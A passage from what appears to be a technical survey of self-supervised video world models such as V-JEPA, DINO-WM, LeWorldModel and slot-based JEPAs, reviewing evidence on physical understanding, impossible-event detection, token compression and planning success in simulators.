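The gap between the two V-JEPA models and the others is too large to be chance. V-JEPA 2.1 succeeded in 83 of the 180 damaged trials, VideoPrism in 12 and VideoMAEv2 in 1. Even the best system failed more than half the time, which is poor for a robot. In the snow, all 28 of V-JEPA 2.1's successes came from pushing the door shut. It never opened the drawer, which requires precise contact with a handle.

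A planner can succeed without a trained predictor, so success alone doesn't show that a world model's learned dynamics were responsible. Alrasheed and colleagues tested this by replacing some of the trained predictors with untrained ones with random weights. With V-JEPA 2 and clean images, the planner still closed the door in 27 of 30 trials, compared with 28 for the trained predictor. Successes at opening the drawer fell from 30 to none, and with V-JEPA 2.1, successes at closing the door in the snow fell from 28 to none. Learned dynamics therefore mattered in the harder cases but weren't needed to close a door in clear view.

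The planning test covers only two training tasks and one new task in a single simulator. The planner follows a series of intermediate images from an expert's demonstration, which help it much more than a single goal image would. V-JEPA 2.1 also uses a finer grid than the other three encoders, with 576 cells per time step against 256 or fewer. Differences in the encoders' pretraining could explain the results here too, so the test is good evidence that these V-JEPA encoders support planning better than the other two, but weaker evidence that latent prediction is the reason.

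### Where motion appears inside the network

An encoder processes video in a series of layers, and a probe can read any of them. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) probed the layers of VideoMAEv2 and three sizes of V-JEPA 2. It tested whether some probes could tell possible from impossible events in simulated clips, where an object might vanish or change shape, and whether others could read the speed, acceleration and direction of a single simulated ball.

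Speed and the size of the acceleration were readable from the earliest layers. Direction became readable only about a third of the way through the network. At the same depth, accuracy at telling possible from impossible events jumped from about 50% to between 85% and 95%. Both signals peaked in the middle layers and then faded towards the output. The largest VideoMAEv2 showed a similar jump, though smaller versions didn't show it reliably, so pixel reconstruction can also produce this kind of information if the model is large enough.

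The fading matters for planning because a planner that uses only the encoder's final output may receive a worse description of the motion than the one in the network's middle layers. It may also be one reason V-JEPA 2.1, which trains on targets from several depths, is the more robust of the two in Alrasheed and colleagues' tests, although neither study checked this.

Joseph and colleagues also asked whether the encoder works like a physics engine, the part of a video game that stores a position and velocity for each object and uses them for every calculation. They found little sign of this:

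- If the encoder stored one velocity and reused it, the features that show direction should also help to reveal impossible events. But only 7% to 13% of the features for impossible events overlapped with those for direction, about what random features would give.
- A velocity in the plane takes two numbers, but direction was spread over 40 to 50 dimensions, and judging whether an event was possible took about 20. (Joseph and colleagues counted them by finding the features a probe relied on, removing them and training a new probe, until no probe did better than chance.)
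- Nothing in the encoder resembled a slot for each object. After the first third of the network, probes could read the ball's direction from patches all over the frame.

The two tasks did share some of the network's computations, those that compare each patch with others close to it in space and time. When Joseph and colleagues suppressed these local comparisons in the layers where direction appears, a probe's fit for direction dropped from 0.97 to 0.14 (1 is perfect), and accuracy on impossible events dropped from 78% to 62%. Accuracy at naming what is in a still photograph hardly changed.

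The number of dimensions is in dispute. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) used the same benchmark, but its probe's accuracy peaked at 70.1% and fell nearly to chance after only two or three directions were removed. One possible reason is that the benchmark's official training videos contain no impossible events, so researchers have to train probes on a much smaller labelled set.

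Of the "objects, motions and concepts" that a compact representation is supposed to hold, the evidence is strongest for motion. Objects are represented in the sense that a probe can locate a drawer handle to within about a centimetre, and Joseph and colleagues could also read the direction of individual objects in scenes with several. But the encoder doesn't seem to keep a separate record for each object. Action categories, which are one kind of concept, can also be read from the representation. A general concept such as solidity, which would apply to any two objects in any scene, is harder to demonstrate.

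### Surprise at impossible events

Developmental psychologists test infants for such concepts by showing them two nearly identical scenes, one of which is impossible. For example, a ball rolls behind a screen and is gone when the screen lifts. If infants look longer at the impossible scene, psychologists infer that it violated an expectation. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) applied the same test to the original V-JEPA in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, measuring prediction error instead of looking time.

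The program gives the encoder the first $C$ frames of a short window, and the predictor forecasts the representation of the next $M$ frames. The slow copy of the encoder then processes the whole window, real future included. With $V$ for the video, the surprise at time $t$ is the difference on the future frames:

$$S_t = \big\lVert \mathrm{pred}(\mathrm{enc}(V_{t:t+C})) - \overline{\mathrm{enc}}(V_{t:t+C+M}) \big\rVert_1$$

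The program slides the window along each video and averages the prediction errors. It counts the video with the higher average as the impossible one. The test needs no labels or probe, so it evaluates the encoder and predictor together.

Garrido and colleagues tested models on pairs of videos, one possible and one impossible, from three benchmarks. V-JEPA picked the impossible video 98% of the time on IntPhys (simple simulated scenes), 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel-lab (real footage). VideoMAEv2 and two language models that accept video did only slightly better than untrained networks. A V-JEPA trained on only 128 hours of distinct video still scored above 70% on every property in IntPhys.

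V-JEPA's high accuracy is limited to a few kinds of event. On GRASP, a smaller version did much better than untrained networks at detecting unsupported objects that failed to fall (98% against 58%), and somewhat better at detecting objects that vanished (71% against 54%). It showed no significant gain on colour changes, objects passing through each other or collisions. This is a serious gap for robots, whose work largely involves contact between objects. Garrido and colleagues suggest that such interactions are rare in the training videos, or that a system may need to act on objects to learn about them.

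The scores on GRASP and InfLevel-lab are also best cases, because Garrido and colleagues chose the context length $C$ separately for each property to maximise accuracy. Using a single length lowered V-JEPA's accuracy only slightly.

Alrasheed and colleagues attribute V-JEPA's sense of direction, seen in the reversal result above, to predicting the future from the past. But according to Garrido and colleagues, V-JEPA's standard training hides the same region of the picture for the whole clip, and the model never has to predict future frames from past ones. When they added that task, IntPhys scores fell slightly. So the sense of direction must come from something else, perhaps from filling in a moving object's path.

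Choosing between paired videos is easier than judging one video, because some scenes are harder to predict than others. In the IntPhys clips about vanishing objects, the average surprise was 0.57 for impossible videos and 0.56 for possible ones, and scores within each group typically varied by more than that difference. The maximum surprise in a video separates the two groups better, because impossible events are usually brief. When scored by maximum surprise, V-JEPA was at least as accurate as people recruited online on every property in IntPhys. V-JEPA and the people both did worse when the impossible event happened behind an obstacle.

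### IntPhys 2 and current scores

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder with 1,416 realistic simulated videos, moving cameras and objects that stay hidden for longer. Each scene comes in four versions. In one example, a ball rolls down a path with or without a brick on it, then either bounces off something or rolls straight on. Rolling on is possible only without the brick, and bouncing only with it, so a model can't do well by preferring one kind of motion.

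The table gives the percentage of correct answers. For the four predictive models at the top, a correct answer means picking the impossible video of a pair, so guessing gives 50%. On IntPhys 2, Gemini and the people judged one video at a time.

| | Original IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 57.5 | 56.4 |
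| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| Cosmos, a video generator | 85.4 | 49.4 | 48.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4 | 55.6 | 56.1 |
| People | – | 96.4 | 92.4 |

V-JEPA 2 got 97 of 172 held-out pairs right, and random guessing would do at least that well about 5% of the time. The models' main-set scores also come from the best of several settings. People did far better on the harder version of the task, with three viewers voting on each video.

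Cosmos nearly matched V-JEPA 2 on the original benchmark, which weakens one of Garrido and colleagues' conclusions. They attributed the success on IntPhys to prediction in a learned representation space and found pixel prediction near chance, but VideoMAEv2 was the only pixel model they tested. Cosmos's training is closer to reconstruction, because it predicts codes from which a decoder can redraw the video.

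Limited memory probably explains part of the drop on IntPhys 2. On the original IntPhys, V-JEPA used windows of 16 frames, covering about two seconds. If a ball stays hidden for longer than the window, the predictor's input contains no evidence that the ball was ever there, however well the encoder represents objects.

Later scores on IntPhys 2 come mostly from probes, which learn from labelled examples, so they aren't directly comparable with scores based on surprise. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports scores of roughly 55% to 68% for every model it tested, and found that video generators scored about as well as encoders. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) reports 78.4% for V-JEPA 2, 76.5% for VideoMAE and 60.8% for V-JEPA 2.1, using a probe that can compare moments in time. All its scores are multiples of 1/51, so the test set apparently had 51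 items and V-JEPA 2 got one more right than VideoMAE. With a simple linear probe, V-JEPA 2 scored only 41.2%, which suggests that much of its higher score depended on the more elaborate probe.

Meta keeps the answers to the held-out set private, so the only way to get a score on it is to submit to Meta's *Leaderboard*. The language models Bordes and colleagues tested date from 2025 or earlier, so their results are weak evidence of what current language models can do.

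### Information a probe can read and information the predictor uses

A probe can detect information that has almost no effect on the model's prediction error. Suppose an encoder outputs 100 numbers, of which 99 describe the lighting and one records whether there is a ball behind the screen. A probe trained on labelled examples will find that one number and be right every time. But prediction error is averaged over all 100. If the ball vanishes and its number is off by 1, the average error rises by 0.01. If the lighting in another clip is harder to predict and each of its 99 numbers is off by an extra 0.02, the average rises by about 0.02. A measure of surprise based on this error would therefore be higher for the lighting than for the missing ball.

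Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, found a gap of this kind in V-JEPA 2. A linear probe could tell possible from impossible events in IntPhys 2 with 57.9% accuracy. That is modest, but the same test gave 49.2% for VideoMAEv2 and 50.0% for simple statistics of colour and change between frames. A probe was 97.7% accurate at identifying which of four colour treatments they had applied to a clip.

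They then tested V-JEPA 2's own prediction error with simulated videos of a falling ball. Below the ball was either a solid platform or an opening, and the ball either stopped at that height or kept falling. V-JEPA 2's average error was higher when the ball stopped, both over the opening, where stopping is impossible, and on the platform, where falling through is impossible. Its error depended on the motion and not on whether the motion was possible, perhaps because a predictor that continues a fall will be right whenever the ball keeps falling.

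Prediction error worked poorly as a detector of impossible events. Hristov and colleagues set an error threshold on one set of clips and applied it to new ones. It gave the right answer 81% of the time over the opening but only 27% of the time on the platform, and it flagged about 69% of the normal videos as impossible, including every video of a ball landing on the platform. The experiment shows that prediction error can rise for reasons unrelated to physics, but it covers one family of simulated scenes, so it doesn't show that V-JEPA 2 lacks physical knowledge. In a separate set of videos, a single repeated frame gave a higher average error than the original motion.

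Maes and colleagues used the same kind of evidence for LeWorldModel, whose prediction error rose when objects in three simulators jumped to random places. Hristov and colleagues confirmed that LeWorldModel and two world models built on the DINOv2 image encoder respond to actions, since the error rose when they supplied the wrong action for a recorded outcome. But changing the colours raised the error too. In one comparison on the block-pushing task, a colour change raised DINO-WM's error about 16 times as much as a wrong action did, each measured against its own baseline. Planners score plans by a similar distance, so a change in lighting since the goal photo was taken could affect a plan's score more than a wrong move.

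The same gap appears in Alrasheed and colleagues' planning results, where encoders with similar probe errors differed widely in success. Probes could read the object's position to within about 2 cm from all four encoders, and after five predicted steps the error was 19 mm for V-JEPA 2.1 and 22 mm for VideoMAEv2. With clean images, planning succeeded in 59 of 60 trials with V-JEPA 2.1 but only 21 with VideoMAEv2. A difference of 3 mm seems unlikely to explain this. With VideoMAEv2, the object's position may have too little effect on the latent distance that the planner minimises.

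A better way to test whether a model uses information in its representation is to change that information and see how the prediction changes, rather than only decode it. Joseph and colleagues altered the features for direction inside V-JEPA 2 and could turn a ball's apparent direction to within half a degree of a chosen angle, but only by adjusting dozens of dimensions together. They measured the result with a probe, so the experiment shows that they controlled the probe's output, but not whether the predictor would have forecast a ball moving the new way.

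## Experiments on fewer tokens, objects and motions

V-JEPA 2-AC's representation of a frame contains more numbers than the frame itself, which slows planning. Assran and colleagues tried 800 candidate actions in each of ten search rounds, and choosing one action took 16 seconds.

Most of this computation comes from the number of vectors, which researchers call tokens. These predictors are transformers, which compare every token with every other. V-JEPA 2-AC's grid of 256 tokens needs about 65,000 comparisons, while 16 tokens would need only 256. LeWorldModel uses a single token of 192 numbers per frame, whereas DINO-WM uses 196 tokens of 384 numbers each, or 75,264 numbers. Maes and colleagues report that LeWorldModel plans up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, finishing a plan in under a second. When they lengthened the vector, planning improved up to a point and then levelled off. They also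 trained a decoder to draw pictures from the predicted vectors. The pictures showed the layout of the scene correctly, but the gripper's angle was sometimes wrong.

### A frame in 128 bits

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) compressed frames much further in *Planning in 8 Tokens*. Their system, CompACT, describes a frame with 8 or 16 tokens, each chosen from a fixed list of 64,000 codes. Each token takes about 16 bits, so eight take about 128 bits, compared with 1.2 million bits for the original frame.

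CompACT starts from the features of DINOv3, a frozen image encoder. A small network with one learned query per token collects information from the whole grid of features and rounds each result to a code. To train this network, a decoder regenerates the much longer code that an existing image compressor produces for the same picture. The decoder can't recover textures and shadows from 128 bits, so it generates plausible ones. CompACT therefore learns by a kind of reconstruction, although its predictor works only on the compact tokens.

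Kim and colleagues then trained predictors on recordings of moving robots and used them to plan two-second paths to a goal image. The table compares CompACT with SD-VAE, a standard image compressor, and FlexTok, which can use any number of tokens up to 256. The error is how far the planned path strays from the recorded one in two datasets, RECON and SCAND.

| Compressor | Tokens per frame | Error, RECON | Error, SCAND | Seconds per plan |
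|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD-VAE | 784 | 1.262 | 1.065 | 178.8 |
| FlexTok | 64 | 1.484 | 1.578 | 16.7 |
| FlexTok | 16 | 1.625 | 1.503 | 14.5 |
| CompACT | 16 | 1.330 | 1.358 | 5.8 |
| CompACT | 8 | 1.373 | 1.391 | 4.8 |

Using CompACT's 16 tokens instead of 784 made planning 31 times faster and raised the error by 5% on RECON. On SCAND the error rose by 28%, which makes it hard to call the two results comparable. Eight CompACT tokens did better than 64 from FlexTok, so the tokens' content seems to matter more than their number. Freezing DINOv3's weights while training the compressor also helped. When Kim and colleagues let them change, the RECON error rose from 1.330 to 1.472.

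The speeds don't isolate the effect of the token count, because the SD-VAE predictor builds each frame by diffusion, which takes many more steps than CompACT needs to fill in its codes. The planning problem was also easy. The search assumed that the robot moves in a straight line and turns at the end, so a plan had only three numbers. No robot drove the planned paths. The supplement to *Planning in 8 Tokens* adds a small test in which a robot arm lifted an object 56% of the time with both 16 and 256 tokens.

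The supplement also has a theoretical argument for extreme compression. If the observation $o$ fixes the best action $a^*$, then the smallest representation $z$ that still allows the best choice has entropy

$$\min H(z) = I(o; a^*) = H(a^*)$$

A robot choosing among eight directions, each equally likely to be best, needs at least 3 bits to identify the best one. This minimum is correct, but we learn little about world models from it. An encoder that reaches it outputs the best action itself, so planning is finished before the predictor starts. A representation for prediction must also support forecasts of the other seven actions' effects, and must still work when the goal changes.

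### Smaller grids for driving

A less drastic option is to keep a grid but make it coarser. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for driving by adding a small trainable network after a frozen DINOv3 encoder. The network merges each 4-by-4 block of cells into one and shortens every vector from 1,024 numbers to 256, so the predictor handles a 64th as many numbers. SIGReg and a stop-gradient keep the added network from collapsing.

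To plan, the system predicts the representation four seconds ahead for each of 256 ready-made paths and picks the path whose prediction is closest to the representation of the goal. The goal is the frame that the car's camera recorded four seconds later. This tests the world model cleanly, but a car on the road would not have that frame. The table gives results on 100 scenes after training on ten hours of video. JEPA-WM is the best design from Terver and colleagues' comparison.

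| Model | Seconds per scene | Final distance from the recorded position (m) | Recorded path ranked first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | 91.8 | 3.9 | 40 |
| JEPA-WM | 101.0 | 4.0 | 45 |
| AD-E2E-JEPA | 0.8 | 4.2 | 27 |
| AD-E2E-JEPA, trained on rollouts | 0.8 | 3.5 | 34 |
| LeWorldModel | 0.7 | 12.4 | 6 |

The coarser grid made planning more than 100 times faster, and its plans ended about as close to the right place, but it ranked the recorded path first less often. Training on 70 hours of video with rollouts closed that gap. The error was then 3.2 m, and the model ranked the recorded path first 47% of the time. A faster model can also check more plans. On the full set of 12,146 scenes, searching 8,192 paths instead of 256 cut the error from 4.0 m to 2.8 m and took 18 seconds per scene.

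LeWorldModel, which uses a single vector, did badly, ending 12.4 m from goals that were about 20 m away. This doesn't prove that one vector is too small to represent a street, because the other models started from DINOv3, while LeWorldModel's encoder learned only from those ten hours, in batches of eight.

A short vector can also contain the wrong things. Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*, trained LeWorldModel on a game with a white ball that bounces by itself and a red ball that the agent moves. The representation did not collapse, but distances in latent space followed only the white ball. Their rank correlation with position was 0.40 for the white ball and zero for the red one, and planning failed because the task was to steer the red one. The test measured only distances, so a probe might still have found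 the red ball. They fixed the problem with a small extra network that had to recover the objects' positions from the representation during training. LeCun suggested much the same in 2022. Both approaches have the drawback that somebody must decide beforehand which objects matter.

### Slot attention

Slots offer a way to make room for every object without naming any. The usual method is slot attention, which Francesco Locatello and colleagues introduced in 2020. It sorts a frame's grid of features into a few vectors without labels:

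1. The program starts with a fixed number of slot vectors.
2. It computes a score for how well each patch of the image matches each slot. It then converts the patch's scores into shares that add up to 1 across the slots, so the slots compete for the patch.
3. Each slot takes an average of the patches, weighted by its shares.
4. A small network updates each slot using its average, and the program repeats steps 2 to 4 a few times.

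With $z_n$ for the features of patch $n$, $s_j$ for slot $j$, and $k$, $q$ and $v$ for learned transformations, steps 2 and 3 are:

$$\alpha_{n,j} = \frac{\exp\big(k(z_n)\cdot q(s_j)/\tau\big)}{\sum_i \exp\big(k(z_n)\cdot q(s_i)/\tau\big)}, \qquad u_j = \frac{\sum_n \alpha_{n,j}\, v(z_n)}{\sum_n \alpha_{n,j}}$$

The constant $\tau$ sets how sharply the slots compete for patches. Suppose half the patches are red, half are blue, and one of two slots starts slightly redder than the other. If the redder slot's score for a red patch is 1 and the other slot's is 0, the redder slot gets 73% of that patch. If the other slot likewise gets 73% of each blue patch, the redder slot's new average is 73% red. It then matches red patches better, and once the scores are 3 and 0, it gets 95% of each red patch. After a few rounds, one slot describes the red object and the other the blue one.

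### Hiding whole objects

A predictor that receives slots may still ignore how objects affect each other. It can forecast a rolling ball quite well by continuing the ball's own path and will be wrong only in the few frames around a collision. Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *Causal-JEPA*, tried to prevent this. Their model, C-JEPA, hides some objects during training for the whole of the observed past, apart from the first frame, which identifies the missing object. The predictor has to work out where the hidden objects went from the movements of the others, and also forecast everything that comes next:

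$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \hat z^{\,i}_{\tau} - z^{\,i}_{\tau}\rVert^2 \,\big|\, i \in \mathcal{M},\ \tau \le t\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \hat Z_{\tau} - Z_{\tau}\rVert^2 \,\big|\, \tau > t\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of hidden objects, $t$ is the current time step and $Z_\tau$ contains all the slots at time $\tau$. The encoder that produces the slots is frozen. During planning, the model receives the complete past.

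Nam and colleagues tested this on CLEVRER, a set of simulated videos of colliding objects with questions about them. Some questions are counterfactual, such as what would happen without one of the objects. A separate network learned to answer the questions from the slots C-JEPA predicted. It got 47.7% of the counterfactual questions right when C-JEPA was trained with no slots hidden, and 68.8% when four of the seven object slots were hidden. The gain depends on the encoder. With a different slot encoder, hiding two slots raised the score from 41.1% to 60.2%, but hiding four lowered it to 34.1%.

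When a ball is hidden from the predictor, the other balls in the recording still bounce off it, so hiding it doesn't show what would happen if it were removed. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* points out that a model can learn that two events go together without learning how changing one would affect the other. *Do-JEPA* (2026) starts from the related premise that interventions can identify causes where observations can't. Nam and colleagues use "causal" to mean predictive links that stay stable when objects are hidden, and they don't claim to recover true causes.

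On Push-T, C-JEPA used six tokens of 128 numbers each, about 1% of the size of DINO-WM's features. It succeeded in 88.7% of trials, compared with 91.3% for DINO-WM, and planning for 50 trials took 11 minutes instead of 96. With the same tokens, success fell to 60.7% using DINO-WM's predictor and to 76.0% using C-JEPA's predictor trained without hiding objects, so hiding objects during training seemed key to C-JEPA's performance.

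*Better Slots, Better Worlds* (Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues, 2026) later cast doubt on that. It found that on Push-T, C-JEPA's slot encoder, VideoSAUR, split objects across slots and mixed them with the background. With these slots, hiding objects raised planning success from 73.3% to 85.3% when the predictor also received the agent's measured position, but made planning worse when it didn't. A better slot encoder reached 84.7% without hiding objects or using the measured position. So on this task hiding seems to have compensated for bad slots, though the retest didn't cover CLEVRER's counterfactual questions.

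Nazirjonov and colleagues also trained world models on slots from different stages of the better encoder's training. Planning success on Push-T rose with standard measures of how cleanly the slots separated objects (correlation about 0.95), then levelled off once the slots were good. Other qualities of the encoder presumably improved over the same period, so the correlation doesn't show that better object separation alone caused the gain.

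### Separating what from where

A cup that slides across a table is still the same cup, so a model needn't describe it afresh in each frame. Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Slot-JEPA*, fix the slots for a whole clip and let only a set of masks change. A mask gives the share of each patch that belongs to a slot:

$$z_{t,n} \approx \sum_{k=1}^{K} m_{t,k,n}\, s_k$$

The slot $s_k$ records what the thing looks like, and the mask $m_{t,k,n}$ records whether it is at patch $n$ at time $t$. For $T$ frames of $N$ patches with $D$ numbers each, this replaces $TND$ numbers with $KD + TKN$, or about 2.5% as many with 16 slots. The predictor then forecasts only the masks.

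Masks also allow a better measure of distance to the goal. Suppose a cup covers one patch, and one plan leaves it 3 patches from its goal while another leaves it 10 patches away. A patch-by-patch comparison scores the plans equally because each result differs from the goal image in two patches. Slot-JEPA instead uses optimal transport, which measures how far the mask has to move. With squared distance, the plans score 9 and 100, so the planner can rank the first as better.

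Wen and colleagues tested this on 108 simulated robot-arm tasks that they assembled themselves. Slot-JEPA succeeded in 93. A planner that used V-JEPA 2.1's patch features succeeded in 38, or 63 with a predictor like Slot-JEPA's, which looks up similar earlier movements. The patch-based planners did worse even though the program gave them the true target position until the gripper was within 30 cm of it. In the room and maze tests, however, Wen and colleagues adjusted the transport cost to account for the walls, so Slot-JEPA's scores of 90% or more there depend partly on built-in knowledge. On Push-T, Slot-JEPA succeeded in 46 of 50 trials and LeWorldModel in 44, a difference too small to mean much.

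### Where slots fail

Slot-JEPA's training rewards slots that can rebuild the patch features, but nothing in it makes a slot correspond to an object. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that one slot may merge several objects or cover only part of one. This is a serious problem for a robot that has to grip a mug by its handle, because the handle may not have its own slot.

Clutter makes this worse. C-JEPA used four slots on Push-T and seven on CLEVRER, and Slot-JEPA used 16. If a kitchen counter had 40 objects on it, some would have to share a slot. VideoSAUR split objects even on Push-T, which has a plain background and contains little besides the agent, the block and the goal. The standard measures of slot quality are less informative for small objects, so researchers can't easily tell whether the encoder has found them. Every model that Nazirjonov and colleagues tested, with or without slots,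 failed when an object's shape changed, probably because a new shape moves differently when pushed.

Wen and colleagues trained their slots on real internet clips, and in the examples they chose to show, the masks follow the same things as the camera moves. But their planning tests, like those of Nam and Nazirjonov, were all in simulators. It is still unclear whether slots found in cluttered real video are good enough for planning.

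Tokens may be able to represent separate objects without a special mechanism such as slots. CompACT has no slots, but Kim and colleagues found that its individual tokens drew on separate regions, such as a building, a gripper or the object it was handling. They attribute this to the frozen DINOv3 features, which already group objects.

### Motions without action labels

Latent actions are an attempt to make up for the missing action labels in ordinary video. One network, an inverse dynamics model $g$, looks at the representations of two consecutive moments, $s_t$ and $s_{t+1}$, and outputs a code $z_t$ for what changed. Another network $p$ has to predict the later moment from the past and the code:

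$$z_t = g(s_t, s_{t+1}), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert s_{t+1} - p(s_{0:t}, z_t) \rVert_1$$

There is an obvious way to cheat, which is for the code to contain the whole next frame. The code therefore has to be small in some sense. Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild*, compared three ways to limit it, using a frozen V-JEPA 2 encoder and YouTube clips:

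- Sparsity, which penalises large values so that the code can't use all its 128 numbers freely.
- Noise, which blurs the code so that fine detail doesn't get through.
- Discrete codes, which restrict the choice to a fixed list. Earlier work mostly used these.

With sparse or noisy codes, Garrido and his co-authors could set the amount of information in the code anywhere from none to unlimited. Discrete codes barely improved on having no code. In a clip where a man walks into the scene, the sparse and noisy codes captured his entrance, and the discrete ones captured only some of the motion. These comparisons computed the code from the real future, so they measure how well a code describes a change that has already happened. Garrido and his co-authors also found that a code can carry too much information. The lowest prediction error was not always best for later tasks, which need codes that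 can be identified without seeing the real future.

The codes carry over between videos, so applying one clip's code to another could make a person enter the second scene too. But YouTube videos show a mix of hands, cars and dancers rather than one common body, and the codes mostly came to describe changes at particular places in the picture, relative to the camera. They also mix the actions of the person filming with those of everyone else. A robot has no command that makes another person walk into view, and LeCun's remark that nobody can reliably tell which changes an agent caused also applies here.

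To plan with such a model, Garrido and his co-authors trained a small controller that translates real robot actions into latent codes. Planning this way on manipulation and navigation tasks worked nearly as well as planning with models trained directly on labelled actions. Only the controller needs some labelled recordings, and the world model learns from unlabelled video. Slot-JEPA does something similar in pretraining, where a network infers a short "pseudo-action" from two successive sets of masks. Wen and colleagues later discard that network and fine-tune the predictor on real actions.

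### Skills as symbols

Concepts such as "pick up" are harder to find in a representation than objects or motions, and one response is to build them into the system. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (Lee, 2026) describes a neuro-symbolic system, which combines neural networks with discrete symbols and rules. An encoder processes the camera images, and a selector picks a skill from a fixed dictionary. A JEPA predictor forecasts the next representation given that skill, and another network turns the forecast into a short series of motor commands.

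Lee trained the system on demonstrations of LIBERO-10, a set of ten long manipulation tasks in a simulator. The system succeeded in 40.0% of 200 attempts with two cameras and 10.5% with one. Lee says that earlier systems have done better and that the figures come from a single training run. But the system is small, with fewer than 20 million trainable weights, and a one-camera version takes 10 to 14 milliseconds per decision on an Apple M4 chip.

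The learned parts included the choice of skill, the motor commands and the visual encoder, which started from random weights. Lee built in the symbols by fixing the dictionary and writing a rule that labelled each moment of the demonstrations with a skill according to the gripper's command. The selector therefore learned to reproduce that rule, which is far from discovering what picking something up means. Lee also wrote a rule for moving from one milestone to the next, but each task had only one goal image, so the experiments never used it. Lee used CLIP, an existing model kept frozen, to interpret the written instructions.

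The predictor's contribution is also unclear. It forecasts the result of a skill rather than of particular movements, and the system doesn't compare alternative rollouts before it acts. Lee varied the cameras and the number of commands executed before the next decision, but these tests don't show how well the system would do without the forecast. Adding a camera nearly quadrupled the success rate, so what the encoder could see probably limited the system more than its choice of skills.

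## Planning experiments in simulators

Researchers usually test planning in simulators, where attempts require few resources and the program stores the true position of every object, so it can check each outcome automatically. The main result is the success rate, the percentage of attempts that end close enough to the goal.

### The tasks

The table lists the main tasks that Terver and colleagues and Maes and colleagues used, with the recordings from which the models learned.

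| Task | What the agent must do | Training recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Push-T | Push a T-shaped block into a target position | About 20,000 expert demonstrations, some with added noise |
| Wall | Move a dot to a target, which may be behind a wall with a door | 1,920 random runs |
| Two-Room | Much the same as Wall | 10,000 runs of a program that heads for the door, then the target |
| Maze | Roll a ball that has momentum to a target | 2,000 random runs |
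| Reacher | Bring both joints of a two-part arm to target angles | 10,000 runs of a trained agent |
| Meta-World reach | Move a robot arm to a target, in one version around a wall | 12,600 runs of agents still in training |
| OGBench cube | Pick up a cube with a robot arm and put it at a target | 10,000 runs of a scripted program |

The difficulty depends heavily on how the start and goal are chosen. Maes and colleagues pick a random moment in a recording as the start and the moment 25 steps later as the goal, then allow 50 steps to get there. The goal is therefore always reachable and never far away. A typical Two-Room recording lasts 92 steps and passes through the door once, so a 25-step stretch includes the doorway in little more than a third of cases, and most of the test problems probably stay inside one room.

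For Wall and Maze, Terver and colleagues drew the start and goal at random and trained their models on aimless movement. DINO-WM succeeded in 64% of attempts on Wall in their tests and 100% on Two-Room in tests by Maes and colleagues, although the two tasks look almost the same. On Push-T, Terver and colleagues kept every goal within reach of a single 30-step plan because their planners did poorly on more distant goals.

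### PLDM and DINO-WM

Most of this work builds on two systems. PLDM, by Vlad Sobal and colleagues, learns its encoder and predictor together, while DINO-WM, by Gaoyue Zhou and colleagues, trains a predictor on frozen DINOv2 features.

Terver and colleagues summarise the original results. On two-dimensional navigation tasks, PLDM generalised better than goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, which trains a policy to reach whatever goal it receives. PLDM's advantage was largest when the recordings showed poor behaviour, since a planner can join the useful parts of several bad runs. DINO-WM beat the world models DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, but only after the experimenters removed those systems' reward labels.

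The lack of reward labels severely handicaps Dreamer and TD-MPC2. Dreamer learns partly by predicting rewards, and TD-MPC2 chooses actions by searching for the highest predicted reward, so each loses a signal it was designed to use. The comparison is a reasonable test of which system learns most from recordings without rewards, but it doesn't show that latent prediction beats Dreamer on the problems Dreamer was built for.

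Rewards also affect these experiments through the data. The models trained on the Meta-World and Reacher recordings never receive a reward, but they learn from the behaviour of agents that did. To produce the Meta-World recordings, Terver and colleagues trained TD-MPC2 agents, which received rewards and the simulator's full description of the scene. They kept only the first 100 episodes of each agent's training, to limit the share of expert behaviour. The Reacher recordings come from another agent trained by reinforcement learning.

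### Changing one component at a time

Terver and colleagues studied which design choices make this kind of planner work. They started with a basic DINO-WM that took only camera input and had a small encoder and a six-layer predictor, then varied each component separately.

DINOv2 and DINOv3 clearly beat V-JEPA and V-JEPA 2 when all the encoders were the same size and produced 256 vectors per frame. Terver and colleagues think this is because DINO features separate objects sharply, so a moving object changes only a few vectors and the predictor can learn its motion easily. V-JEPA features spread each object over more of the grid. DINO encoders also learn by matching representations, without reconstructing pixels, so this result isn't evidence for pixel prediction. The tests didn't include V-JEPA 2.1, whose training aims to recover local detail.

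V-JEPA was also at a disadvantage because it is a video encoder and these predictors need a separate representation of each frame. Terver and colleagues gave it every frame twice, as a two-frame clip with no motion. This worked much better than feeding it real consecutive frames, but it means the comparison doesn't test what V-JEPA encodes about motion.

Adding the agent's body position as an input consistently helped. Without it, the Meta-World arm got close to its target and then oscillated, because small movements near the goal barely change the image. Adding a second camera frame also helped a lot, because a single frame doesn't show how fast anything is moving. Three frames worked best in simulators and five on Droid, a dataset of real robot recordings.

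Training on two-step rollouts led to better planning than training on one-step prediction. Longer rollouts made planning worse in simulators, but six steps worked best on Droid. Terver and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. Training a predictor on its own imperfect outputs makes it magnify errors less, but also makes it slightly less accurate on clean inputs. The loss of accuracy matters more in simulators because the scenes there are so regular.

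Larger encoders and deeper predictors did not improve results in simulators, but they steadily improved results on Droid. One reason may be that the simulated tasks are too simple to need them. Another is that a larger encoder can make planning harder. In a Meta-World episode, the distance to the goal varied about a tenth as much, in relative terms, with a large encoder as with a small one, so good and bad plans received more similar scores.

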